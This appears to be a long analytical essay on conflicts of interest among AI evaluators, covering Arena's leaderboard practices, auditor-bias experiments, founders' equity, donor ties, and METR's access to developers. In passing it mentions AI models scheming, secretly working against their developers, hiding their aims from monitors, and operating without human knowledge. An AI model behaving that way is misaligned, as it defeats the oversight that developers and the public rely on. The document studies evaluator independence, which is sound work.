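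Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score 10 points up or down, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that submits one version gets no such advantage. Real versions differ in quality, so part of Meta's advantage may have come from finding a better model, but readers could not tell how much was luck without seeing the other 26 scores.

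Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters without telling their developers. Its official list of retired models contained only 47.

Arena's *Our response* denied giving anyone preferential treatment. The company argued that any developer could submit as many private versions as it liked while there was capacity, and that large developers submitted more because they built more models. It added that it had helped Cohere, a smaller developer, test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and acknowledged this in their paper. They therefore also had an interest in the dispute.

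Shares probably don't explain Arena's behaviour in this case, because Arena was an academic project for nearly all of the period studied, January 2024 to April 2025. Singh and colleagues suggested that the problems might have grown out of a series of concessions to large developers. Since then, Arena has acquired shareholders and, as The Next Web reported, a large income from developers whose models it ranks. Concessions first made for convenience would now also please paying customers.

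Arena's rules have become stricter in some respects. Under its policy (Arena, 2026), the company cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and it publishes the score at the end. If a score comes from votes collected before a model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes help correct the inflation, because a version that was lucky in the first round is no more likely than any other to be lucky again.

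Evaluators may also agree to secrecy in their contracts. Developers have legitimate secrets to protect and often want to review a report before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly strict review terms could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. Negotiating better terms takes time and may annoy the client, so owners who want the contract have less reason to insist on them than the public would like.

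### Why honest researchers may still be biased

People can have all of these biases without lying. In psychology, self-serving bias is the tendency to reach conclusions that suit oneself while believing one is being fair. For example, people dividing scarce resources sincerely think they deserve more than neutral observers think they do. People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. A founder who sells protection against prompt injection might accept, after one reading, a study showing that such attacks are common, but spend a week looking for flaws in a study showing that they are rare.

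Moore and colleagues based their account of auditing on this research. They argued that deliberate corruption is probably rare and that unconscious bias is much more common. They used the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that professionals mostly fail to notice.

They described how an auditor might go wrong over four years. In the first year, she lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that she should have objected before. By the third, she is approving accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix them before the next audit. In the fourth, she and the client are hiding what they have done. Only this last step looks like fraud, and she might have refused if the client had asked for it at the start.

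An AI evaluator could follow a similar path. A tester might agree to call an alarming result preliminary because the developer has promised a fix. If the next model fails the same test, a blunt report would lead readers to ask why the first report was so mild.

If this account is right, investigators will rarely find an email in which somebody agrees to distort a result. In 2000 US regulators looked for such evidence in auditing, and the industry answered that nobody could point to a single audit spoiled by consulting work. Moore and colleagues compared finding such an audit to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. The comparison is fair, but epidemiologists proved the danger of smoking by comparing large numbers of people, and nobody has done a similar study of AI evaluators, which weakens the critics' case.

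Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the idea on auditors in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They recruited 139 professionals from one of the four largest accounting firms and gave each five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them, and the rest that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into the company. Everyone then judged whether the company's accounts followed the rules.

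Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. When the auditors had to work out the right figures themselves, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The experiment tested a weak form of pressure, since the client was imaginary and no fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The experiment still found an effect, which suggests that real clients could have a larger one, but this is one modest result from a single firm.

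A second experiment in the same paper tested whether people could set aside their bias when they were paid to do so. The participants were 112 members of the public, in groups of four. In each group, one person acted as the buyer of a company and one as the seller, and each had an adviser. After advising their side, the advisers privately estimated the company's true value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of experts.

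The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers realised that their role had affected them, but thought it had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million. In fact, their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Some advisers in this experiment got a fixed fee, some got more money if their side did well, and some hoped their side would reward them with future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, which is awkward for critics of share ownership. Taking a side seemed to be enough to bias them. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a salaried tester with no shares could be nearly as biased as the founder. But there were only 56 advisers, spread over six combinations of role and payment, and the sums were a few dollars each. The study could easily have missed a moderate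 effect of money, and it can't show what a stake worth millions does.

Other scholars thought Moore and his colleagues were moving too fast. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The two sides disagreed partly about who should bear the burden of proof, and people debating AI evaluators disagree about this too.

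### What the incentives look like in numbers

An invented example shows why the same person might speak publicly about AI risks in general but say little about the risks a particular client poses. A founder owns 8% of an evaluator worth $300 million, a stake worth $24 million. One developer supplies 30% of the company's revenue. Assume the company's value is proportional to its revenue. If the developer leaves, her stake loses 30% of its value, or $7.2 million. If a new law requires more testing and lifts revenue by half, her stake gains $12 million.

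She is considering two publications. The first, a harsh report on the developer's latest model, would raise the chance of losing that client by 10 percentage points and the chance of the law passing by 1 point. The second, a warning about all AI models that names no client, would raise the chance of the law passing by 2 points and the chance of losing the client by only 1 point, because it would leave the developer no worse off than its rivals.

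| | Harsh report on the client | Warning about all models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the client leaving | 10% × $7.2 million = $0.72 million | 1% × $7.2 million = $0.072 million |
| Expected gain from the law | 1% × $12 million = $0.12 million | 2% × $12 million = $0.24 million |
| Net effect on her stake | Loss of $0.60 million | Gain of $0.168 million |

She would lose money by publishing the report and make money by publishing the warning, and neither amount depends on whether the report or the warning is true. If both are true, the public should hear both, but she has a financial reason to publish only the warning.

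She has these incentives even though she owns no shares in the developer she audits, the condition that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends for lead auditors.

The size of her stake affects how much money is involved, but not which choice pays more. An employee with options worth $240,000 would face the same incentives at a hundredth of the scale, assuming the options moved in line with the company's value. Which choice pays more depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from one client. If the developer supplied only 5% of it, the expected loss from the harsh report would fall to $0.12 million, equal to the expected gain from the law. An evaluator with many small clients can therefore be blunter at less financial risk than one that depends on two or three large developers.

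The assumptions about how people respond matter just as much. Developers may dislike general warnings too, particularly if they are lobbying against the law. If a general warning raised the chance of losing the client by more than 3.3 percentage points, she would lose money by giving it and have a reason to keep quiet about everything. The law might also attract new competitors, and the company's revenue might then grow by much less than half. But losing a famous client could frighten off others and cut the company's value by more than 30%, which would give her more reason to be gentle.

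The example also leaves out reputation. An evaluator sells credibility, and customers may leave if they learn that it hid a serious problem. Suppose exposure would halve the company's value and cost the founder $12 million. Suppressing the harsh report saves her $0.60 million, so she would expect to lose money overall if suppression raised the chance of exposure by more than 5 percentage points. The warning earns her less, so an increase of 1.4 points would be enough to deter her from exaggerating it. In practice, though, exaggerating a vague warning may be safer for her than hiding a report, because it's hard to prove that a general claim about future danger was exaggerated.

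Concern for reputation restrains owners most when outsiders can check the work soon after it appears. Moore and colleagues doubted that it was enough to restrain auditors, because a client's anger is immediate while a scandal is uncertain and may be years away. Owners' interests may also differ from the company's. A founder who expects to sell her shares next year would lose little from a scandal that broke in five years' time, so she has much less reason to protect the company's name than a founder who means to keep them. The effect of reputation also depends on who the customers are. Insurers and regulators lose out if an evaluator misses a danger, so a reputation for strictness would help to win their business. A developer that wants a favourable quotation for its launch announcement might prefer an evaluator known for mild criticism.

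## The case that commercial stakes help safety research

Most defenders of AI safety companies argue that selling safety work, or founding companies to do it, makes AI safer. They treat the founders' shares as part of this arrangement and rarely defend researchers' shares directly. But an evaluator can charge fees and remain a nonprofit, as METR does when it advises the European AI Office. An evaluator that becomes a company can also raise money from investors while paying its researchers only salaries. Letting researchers own shares is therefore a separate choice that needs its own justification.

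Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, made the fullest case for safety companies in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal post published alongside Apollo's announcement that it was becoming one. Hobbhahn uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can do research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He was unusually open about the weak points of his case, and said he personally worried about motivated reasoning. Several other defenders of safety companies also run or invest in them.

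### What customers pay for and what they reveal

Hobbhahn's main claim is that some tools both make advanced AI safer and sell at a profit. His examples include automated tests, red-teaming and monitoring AI agents. The claim depends on today's work carrying over to future systems, which he expects because he thinks the first AI able to automate AI research will be a scaled-up version of current models. It also depends on customers' everyday problems resembling the dangerous ones. For example, better access controls help a business stop outsiders stealing its data and help a developer stop a model secretly working against it. A company can therefore practise on data theft, which is common, and apply what it learns to the rarer problem.

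Companies also get feedback from their customers. *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026) argues that companies inside the AI supply chain learn which safety measures are valuable. Carol N and Austin Chen (2026) argue in *Don't default to nonprofit* that donors typically take 3 to 12 months between funding decisions and have to guess what people will find useful, while paying users give feedback within days.

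But customers can only report the failures they notice. A business will quickly complain if its AI agent deletes a database, but it won't notice a model that successfully hides its aims, so strong sales of a monitor don't show that it would catch such a model. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising product, but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified either the demand for it or its value for more advanced systems.

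A commenter who was considering building monitors raised two further problems. Good monitors make AI more commercially useful, which could speed up its development, and the best examples of misbehaviour might be in customers' private code, where researchers could not publish them. Hobbhahn replied that monitors for ordinary users were unlikely to advance the frontier, since developers employ hundreds of people to do that. He did not address privacy, and the commenter asked about it again.

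Evaluators can work with developers without charging them. Of the four organisations that OpenAI let inside in November 2026, METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and METR takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, a company, is sending six evaluators for four months. The case for selling a product is stronger with ordinary businesses, which have little reason to show outsiders how their agents fail unless they get something useful in return.

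Sales can also draw an evaluator away from the work that matters most, which Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". A company that sells safety tests may find that developers will pay more for tests of raw ability, or for simulated tasks for training their models. Its managers can tell themselves that the extra income will fund safety research later, and because this is sometimes true, it is hard to tell when they are fooling themselves.

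Hobbhahn had given the same warning two years earlier, in a comment on *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a December 2023 post by Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire. The ideas included red-teaming, auditing and monitoring businesses. Hobbhahn wrote that the forces pulling a company towards profit are "much more tangible than the forces pulling towards safety". He imagined an evaluator that sets out to test the most advanced models, finds that only a few developers make them, and gradually shifts to serving the many businesses that would pay for tests of weaker systems. Ho agreed that a safety company's business model had to fit its mission, and that its culture and investors mattered too.

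Apollo Research has since become a company, and it plans to start with customers at the frontier of building or using AI agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. Hobbhahn had warned about this direction, though Apollo also promised to expand its research and keep its product team separate. His 2026 post suggests that he became more hopeful because, since late 2024, models have shown early versions of failures that researchers had predicted, such as scheming, and ordinary customers now sometimes run into them. If so, serving the wider market conflicts less with frontier safety than it did in 2023.

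### Money that only a company can raise

Hobbhahn expected that a safety organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated research in 2026 or 2027, and thought investors would usually provide that money faster than donors. In *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, calebp (2025) thought it extremely difficult to run a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year, which would pay for about 150 people.

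Organisations may also become companies for practical reasons unrelated to making their researchers rich. Luthien, a small AI safety group, did so partly because a start-up programme it had joined accepted only for-profit companies. It also found grants slow, and was still waiting for the US tax authorities to make donations tax-deductible.

Ben Stewart, who works for the philanthropic organisation Longview but wrote in a personal capacity, questioned in comments on Carol N and Chen's post whether investors would keep this advantage. He argued that a large increase in donations to AI safety could soon let nonprofits grow faster and spend less time raising money. He also estimated that venture capital firms invest $4 million to $8 million a year per employee. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, gives away about $5.9 million per employee. By these rough figures, some of which came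 from an AI model, venture capital firms move more money mainly because they employ far more people. Carol N replied that grantmakers may be slow because they fear funding harmful or poor projects, in which case more money would not speed them up. Stewart accepted that this was a reasonable worry.

Investors also expect a return, and Stewart thought this would usually conflict with doing good. The most profitable companies and the most beneficial ones tend to be extreme cases, and founders generally have to pursue one goal obsessively to reach either extreme, so a company that does well on both is likely to be rare. Hobbhahn accepted that some work, including theoretical research and most AI governance work, does not belong in companies. Geoff Ralston (2025), whose Safe AI Fund invested in Apollo, cited the $300 billion cybersecurity industry in *How profits can drive AI safety* as proof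 that safety can be profitable. But he thought purely profit-driven solutions were unlikely to address the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned AI.

How investors expect to get their money back can also affect whether a company shares its research. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, written in 2024 by a group at the consulting company AE Studio, called for more safety companies. A commenter who worked at an AI start-up pointed out that investors make large profits when a company lists on a stock exchange or is sold to a bigger company. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a sale to an AI developer looks more likely than a listing, and a company hoping for a sale has a reason to keep its discoveries private. The group replied that a listing might still be possible if companies grew faster than usual, but did not dispute the point about secrecy. That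 point applies especially to an evaluator whose discoveries include the buyer's failings.

### When a reputation keeps an evaluator honest

Defenders answer the charge that shareholders will go easy on clients by arguing that an evaluator nobody trusts has little to sell. Arena's founders made this argument in April 2025 when they announced their company, then called LMArena. LMArena wrote that neutrality and the community's trust would always be "essential to the success of our business".

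How much reputation disciplines an evaluator depends on whether its mistakes are discovered and what its customers want, and both vary by service.

| Service | How a mistake comes to light | What the paying customer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Private red-teaming before a release | Users break the model in a way the evaluator missed | A full list of weaknesses to fix |
| Monitoring a business's AI agents | False alarms annoy staff at once, but missed failures may show only after damage | Few disasters and few interruptions |
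| Public rankings of models | Outsiders repeat the tests, if the tests are open | A high place, if the customer's own model is ranked |
| Published reports on catastrophic risk | An accident happens, or another evaluator with similar access disagrees | To be believed, and to release the model |

Reputation is most effective as a check on evaluators in private red-teaming. If an obvious attack succeeds the week after a model's release, the developer knows whom to blame and can hire somebody else. Reputation is least effective for reports on rare catastrophes. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand a year, when it is really one in fifty. The chance of five years without an accident is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the evaluator would probably keep its reputation for at least five years despite underestimating the risk by a factor of 20.

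Current reporting practices hide even ordinary mistakes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers' system cards at the end of 2025 often left out details of the methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators. If the public doesn't know who worked on an evaluation, the evaluator can't lose public trust over its mistakes. Most evaluations also tested a system at only one point in time, although developers often update their systems. If a system fails after an update, the evaluator can fairly reply that it tested a different version, and outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator would have missed the problem anyway.

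Developers have some reason to want accurate evaluations. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what its models can do and how well their safeguards work, and such evidence would not be persuasive if the evaluator were known for flattery. But a developer that wants to convince the public gains most from an evaluator who is both trusted and favourable. This gives the evaluator a reason to be strict in general but lenient when the result matters most to the client.

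In a 2026 comment, Park doubted that developers need outsiders for the problems they most want to fix. A flaw that spoils a model's training costs the developer money, so the developer already looks hard for such flaws, and it knows its own systems better than any outsider could. If Park is right, outside evaluators matter most for dangers that the developer has less reason to look for, which are also the ones where the developer, as their customer, cares least about accuracy.

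Selling other services to the same customers weakens the discipline further. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses companies such as Scale AI that supply developers with training data and also rank their models on private tests. Such a company has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients' strengths, and outsiders can't inspect the questions to check. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares the risk to that at credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies depended on their reputation for judging debt but were paid by the companies that issued it.

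It would help if evaluators repeated one another's tests. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026) notes that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already test some models after release on open benchmarks, although their scores are not the most cited. It also recommends that no single funder be indispensable to an evaluator. Both measures would work as well for nonprofits as for companies. A nonprofit also has a reputation to protect, even though its staff own no shares in it, because it would lose donors and access if it lost its credibility.

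### What researchers' own shares add

The most practical argument for giving researchers shares is recruitment. Carol N and Chen pointed out that companies can offer equity and have more freedom to pay market rates. AE Studio's group added that many people want to help with AI safety but have general technical skills better suited to a company than to independent research. More safety companies would give them an alternative to working for companies building more powerful AI. Stewart replied that nonprofits can pay well too, citing the Gates Foundation's chief executive, who earned $1.7 million a year, but agreed that they would struggle to match what company founders make from equity.

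Recruitment is a legitimate reason to give researchers shares, but it mostly supports modest grants to staff. It justifies a founder's much larger stake only if the founder would otherwise have gone elsewhere or never started the company. Defenders of these stakes give no figures on how many researchers shares have kept from joining AI developers, and METR and Transluce recruit without offering shares.

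Defenders also argue that the field needs its experts to found companies. Hobbhahn thought a purely profit-driven company would struggle to build good safety tools, because the people who understand the risks best work at nonprofits or developers. He thought such a company would also tend to act only after customers had been harmed, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field honours original research more than building organisations. Its examples of neglected organisations include nonprofits as well as companies, so it supports founding organisations more than holding a financial stake in them.

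Experts don't need to own shares to share what they know. Dan Hendrycks, for example, kept advising Gray Swan after agreeing to give up his shares. The need for expertise is a stronger argument against a rule that would bar shareholders from advising governments or reviewing developers' safety plans. Such a rule would leave officials with worse advice if the few people who understand a new kind of attack all own shares in companies that sell defences against it, but would do little harm if METR or a university has someone equally good.

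AE Studio's group wrote that companies encourage an "ownership mentality", with more accountability and dedication, and some people see ownership as a sign of commitment. Shares show belief in a company only to the extent that the owner gave something up for them. A founder who paid almost nothing for her shares shows little by holding them, though she may have shown a good deal by leaving a secure job. A researcher who turns down $500,000 a year at a developer for $200,000 and some options at an evaluator gives up $300,000 a year, which shows that she expects the evaluator to do well but not that its findings are right.

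A warning can be more believable when it conflicts with the speaker's financial interest. Vaniver, who co-wrote the AE Studio post under that name, disclosed that he and his husband held a stake in OpenAI, and said he would happily see it burn if that meant being alive in a few decades. An OpenAI shareholder who calls for caution may lose money if it slows the company down, whereas a shareholder in a red-teaming company may profit from the same warning.

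Chen gave the most direct defence of founders becoming rich. In reply to Stewart, he argued that shares record who contributed what far better than a charity's informal sense of who deserves credit. A founder who sells a successful company can then fund other projects without first persuading a grantmaker. Stewart doubted that pay tracks contribution so well, since many senior engineers add more value than a chief executive who earns far more. He also thought that people should gain influence through their judgement and track record. He suggested that funders could give a successful nonprofit founder a budget to distribute to other projects, but admitted that such schemes often struggle because the people chosen are too busy to spend the money well.

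Chen's argument concerns founders in general, and the post he wrote with Carol N makes an exception that covers many evaluators. They name Apollo Research, Goodfire and Gray Swan as examples of organisations that sell safety services to AI developers or their customers, but advise anyone who wants to be a watchdog over AI developers not to take the developers' money. They also consider research for publication and public advocacy better suited to nonprofits, although they would welcome ways of turning such work into companies. A researcher who sells tests to developers while publishing on AI risk and advising governments combines commercial services with work that Chen and Carol N think suits nonprofits better.

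## The case that donors, access and future jobs matter more than shares

METR has no shareholders and takes no money from AI developers, as Carol N and Chen advise for watchdogs. Some critics think this protects its independence much less than people assume. A nonprofit still needs donations to pay its staff and needs developers to give it access, and its staff may later want to work for a developer. If these are the main pressures on evaluators, rules about shares would not address most of the problem.

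### Who pays for the nonprofits

The AI Evaluator Forum, the twelve organisations behind the AEF-1 conditions, has published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside developers. In it, the Forum asks developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the ties of the Forum's members to see whether they met that description. He found that billionaires invest in AI developers and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between developers, charities and evaluators.

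Much of the charities' money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel about a similar arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies.

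The map shows that ties exist but not how strong they are. A job someone left years ago is a much weaker pressure than a grant that pays half an organisation's salaries. Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that the billionaires had moved their shares into charitable funds, or that former employees had sold theirs. He answered that he was criticising the structure, whatever the individuals in it intended, and that independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator. He took this test from METR's own policy, where the question is whether such a person, knowing every detail of a conflict, would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that standard he doesn't need to show that anybody distorted a finding, but he also can't show that donors have more influence than shareholders.

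SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traced one of METR's grants back to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspected that Coefficient and RAND had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If that total includes the RAND grant, the grant is about 14% of it, so METR could survive losing it.

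Epoch AI, the nonprofit that tests models on open benchmarks, depends far more on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Coefficient has given about 96% of the money in that list, which covers donations of $70,000 or more. Epoch has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Although it issues no shares itself, it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it can gain directly when the AI industry prospers.

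### How a developer's share price reaches a nonprofit

Transluce is unusually open about its income. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations that were not tied to a particular project. Transluce received nothing from the developers themselves, and as of November 2026 it had never carried out a paid evaluation.

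Developers pay their staff partly in shares. An employee who wants to support an evaluator can donate some of those shares, or sell them and donate the cash. Either way, the same number of shares pays for more work when the price is high. A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest listing ever. A successful listing could therefore bring more money to the organisations that assess Anthropic.

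A nonprofit with an income of $10 million and the same mix of donors as Transluce would lose $1.6 million if Anthropic's share price halved and Anthropic's employees gave the same number of shares. That is a serious loss, but a single report is very unlikely to halve a large company's value. If a harsh report lowered the price by 1%, the nonprofit would lose $32,000, about 0.3% of its income. Its managers would have little reason to soften the report to protect the share price.

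They might worry more about offending the donors. If the harsh report created a 10% chance that every donor at Anthropic would stop giving, the expected loss would be $320,000, ten times as much. But the donors might not react this way. People who pay for outside scrutiny of their own employer may well want it to be tough, and they decide separately from the company and from one another. Donors also have no control over an unrestricted gift once Transluce has received it, although they can decide not to give again.

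Defenders can reasonably say that donations need not buy influence, and no published evidence shows that these donations did. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse, from evaluating that developer's systems. This rule works for individuals, but the organisation still depends on donors, because donations help pay everyone's salary. Transluce addresses that dependence mainly through disclosure. When it publishes an evaluation of a particular system, it states whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's close competitors or their employees.

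Transluce's figures may still understate how much of its income depends on developers' share prices. It counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. The 32% would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic in 2024, kept a large holding and gave part of it to Transluce in 2025. METR refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction, but its rule doesn't mention former employees either.

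Donors may have the most influence when they choose which organisations to support. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and people who fear that outcome have good reason to fund it. Their choices can affect which risks get studied without changing anyone's mind. If most of the money comes from people with the same worry, the public will learn more about that danger than about others, even if every finding is accurate. Evaluators that sell to businesses have a similar problem, because their customers decide which risks get attention.

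### What evaluators give up for access

The best evidence that dependence affects what evaluators publish comes from METR itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The report states that METR's work relied on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how METR ran the project.

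It let any company withdraw silently until that company approved the use of its private information. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety.

METR stood by its conclusions. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is often good practice, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. Still, METR made these decisions partly to stay on good terms with the companies it was assessing. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that Hendrycks's, Kolter's or Anthropic's shares changed anything, but that may only be because METR is more candid than most organisations. A company that needs to win clients and reassure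 investors has less reason to publish such a list, so METR's admission doesn't show that access has more influence than shares.

Developers' power over what METR publishes has varied a lot, even between reviews of the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

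METR had better terms for its next major project. From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR was free to tell readers that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

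Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cancelled part of the project midway, before METR reached any conclusion. That part would have checked how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

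When readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement, and so on its independence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argued that evaluators couldn't simply verify companies' claims, because the science of losing control of AI was too immature to have settled methods for measuring the danger. If so, two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same private data, and outsiders couldn't tell whether one of them had been too lenient.

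METR's record also contains good evidence against the critics. In May 2026, METR wrote that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of the company's models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

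METR disagreed with Anthropic again the following month. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. An evaluator that was simply protecting its access would probably have avoided both criticisms. It is harder to know what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that kept Anthropic from making a major release.

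METR also depends on developers for free use of their models, which they normally charge for by the token. SE Gyges thought that METR's tokens were worth millions of dollars and that accepting them while refusing cash did not make METR independent. METR needs some tokens to test a model, but it also uses them for its own research and engineering, so a developer that stopped supplying them could disrupt work unrelated to the evaluation of its models.

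### Friends, spouses and job offers

Evaluators and developers also share friends, relatives and former colleagues. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in September, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought evaluators were too close to the leading developers. METR investigated an AI incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

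A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, but the marriage would matter again if the same investigator examined OpenAI in future. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, but the complaint was about personal relationships. Christiano also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project.

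METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would not be allowed to audit that client.

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials responded that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to let evaluators hire from developers, but a weaker reason to let someone assess a friend's or spouse's employer when a colleague could do it instead. Such a colleague may be hard to find, though. METR has only about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges, and few of them may have the right skills.

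Developers can look for evaluators outside the community. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and the nonprofit SecureBio. A consulting firm's staff probably have fewer friends among AI researchers, but the firm still needs clients.

Critics of METR's social circle also worry that friends at a developer might make an evaluator more lenient, and that ties to effective altruism might make it more alarmed about AI. Someone with both kinds of ties could be pulled in either direction, and readers can't tell from the ties alone which pull was stronger.

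Job offers create a more specific conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, so one member could have greatly influenced the result. Bot Mutiny gives no dates for the talks. The conflict was small if they ended before the work began, but more serious if the evaluator was considering the offer while interviewing Anthropic's staff. Even then, the reviewer could have caught a biased analysis.

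The chance of a future job has a dollar value that can be compared with the value of shares. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 a year at an evaluator and could earn $500,000 at a developer. The move would earn her an extra $1.2 million over four years. If publishing a harsh report lowered her chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, she would lose $120,000 in expected earnings.

In the earlier example of an evaluator worth $300 million, the risk of losing the client cost the founder $720,000 on average, so the founder's shares matter six times as much as the job would. The same risk would cost an employee with $240,000 of options only $7,200, which makes the job matter nearly 17 times as much as the shares.

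The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers avoid hiring their critics. They may instead prefer testers who find the most problems, in which case a harsh but careful report would improve a tester's chances of being hired. The prospect of a job gives no incentive to a tester who never wants to work for a developer.

### Shares compared with other dependences

These pressures differ in who feels them and in how easily an evaluator can remove them.

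| Dependence | Likely size | How long it lasts | Who benefits | How easily outsiders can see it | How easily it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity in the evaluator | Millions of dollars for a successful founder, usually far less for staff | Until the holder sells or gives it away | The holder personally | Hard to see in a private company unless the holder discloses it | The holder can divest and keep working |
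| Fees from developers | A large part of income if there are few clients | The length of a contract, plus any hope of renewal | The company, its owners and its staff | Clients' names are often public, but amounts rarely are | The evaluator can refuse the next contract if it has other income |
| Donations | From a small part of income to nearly all of it | Often a year or more, with hopes of renewal | The nonprofit and its staff | Easy to see if the nonprofit publishes its donors and their shares of revenue | The nonprofit can refuse the money but must replace it |
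| Access and free tokens | Essential for studying unreleased models | As long as the evaluator does this work | The evaluator and its staff's careers | Visible only if the evaluator publishes the terms | The evaluator can't give up access and still do the work |
| Job prospects at developers | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | Much of a career | The individual | Almost invisible before an offer | A waiting period can delay a move, but hopes remain |

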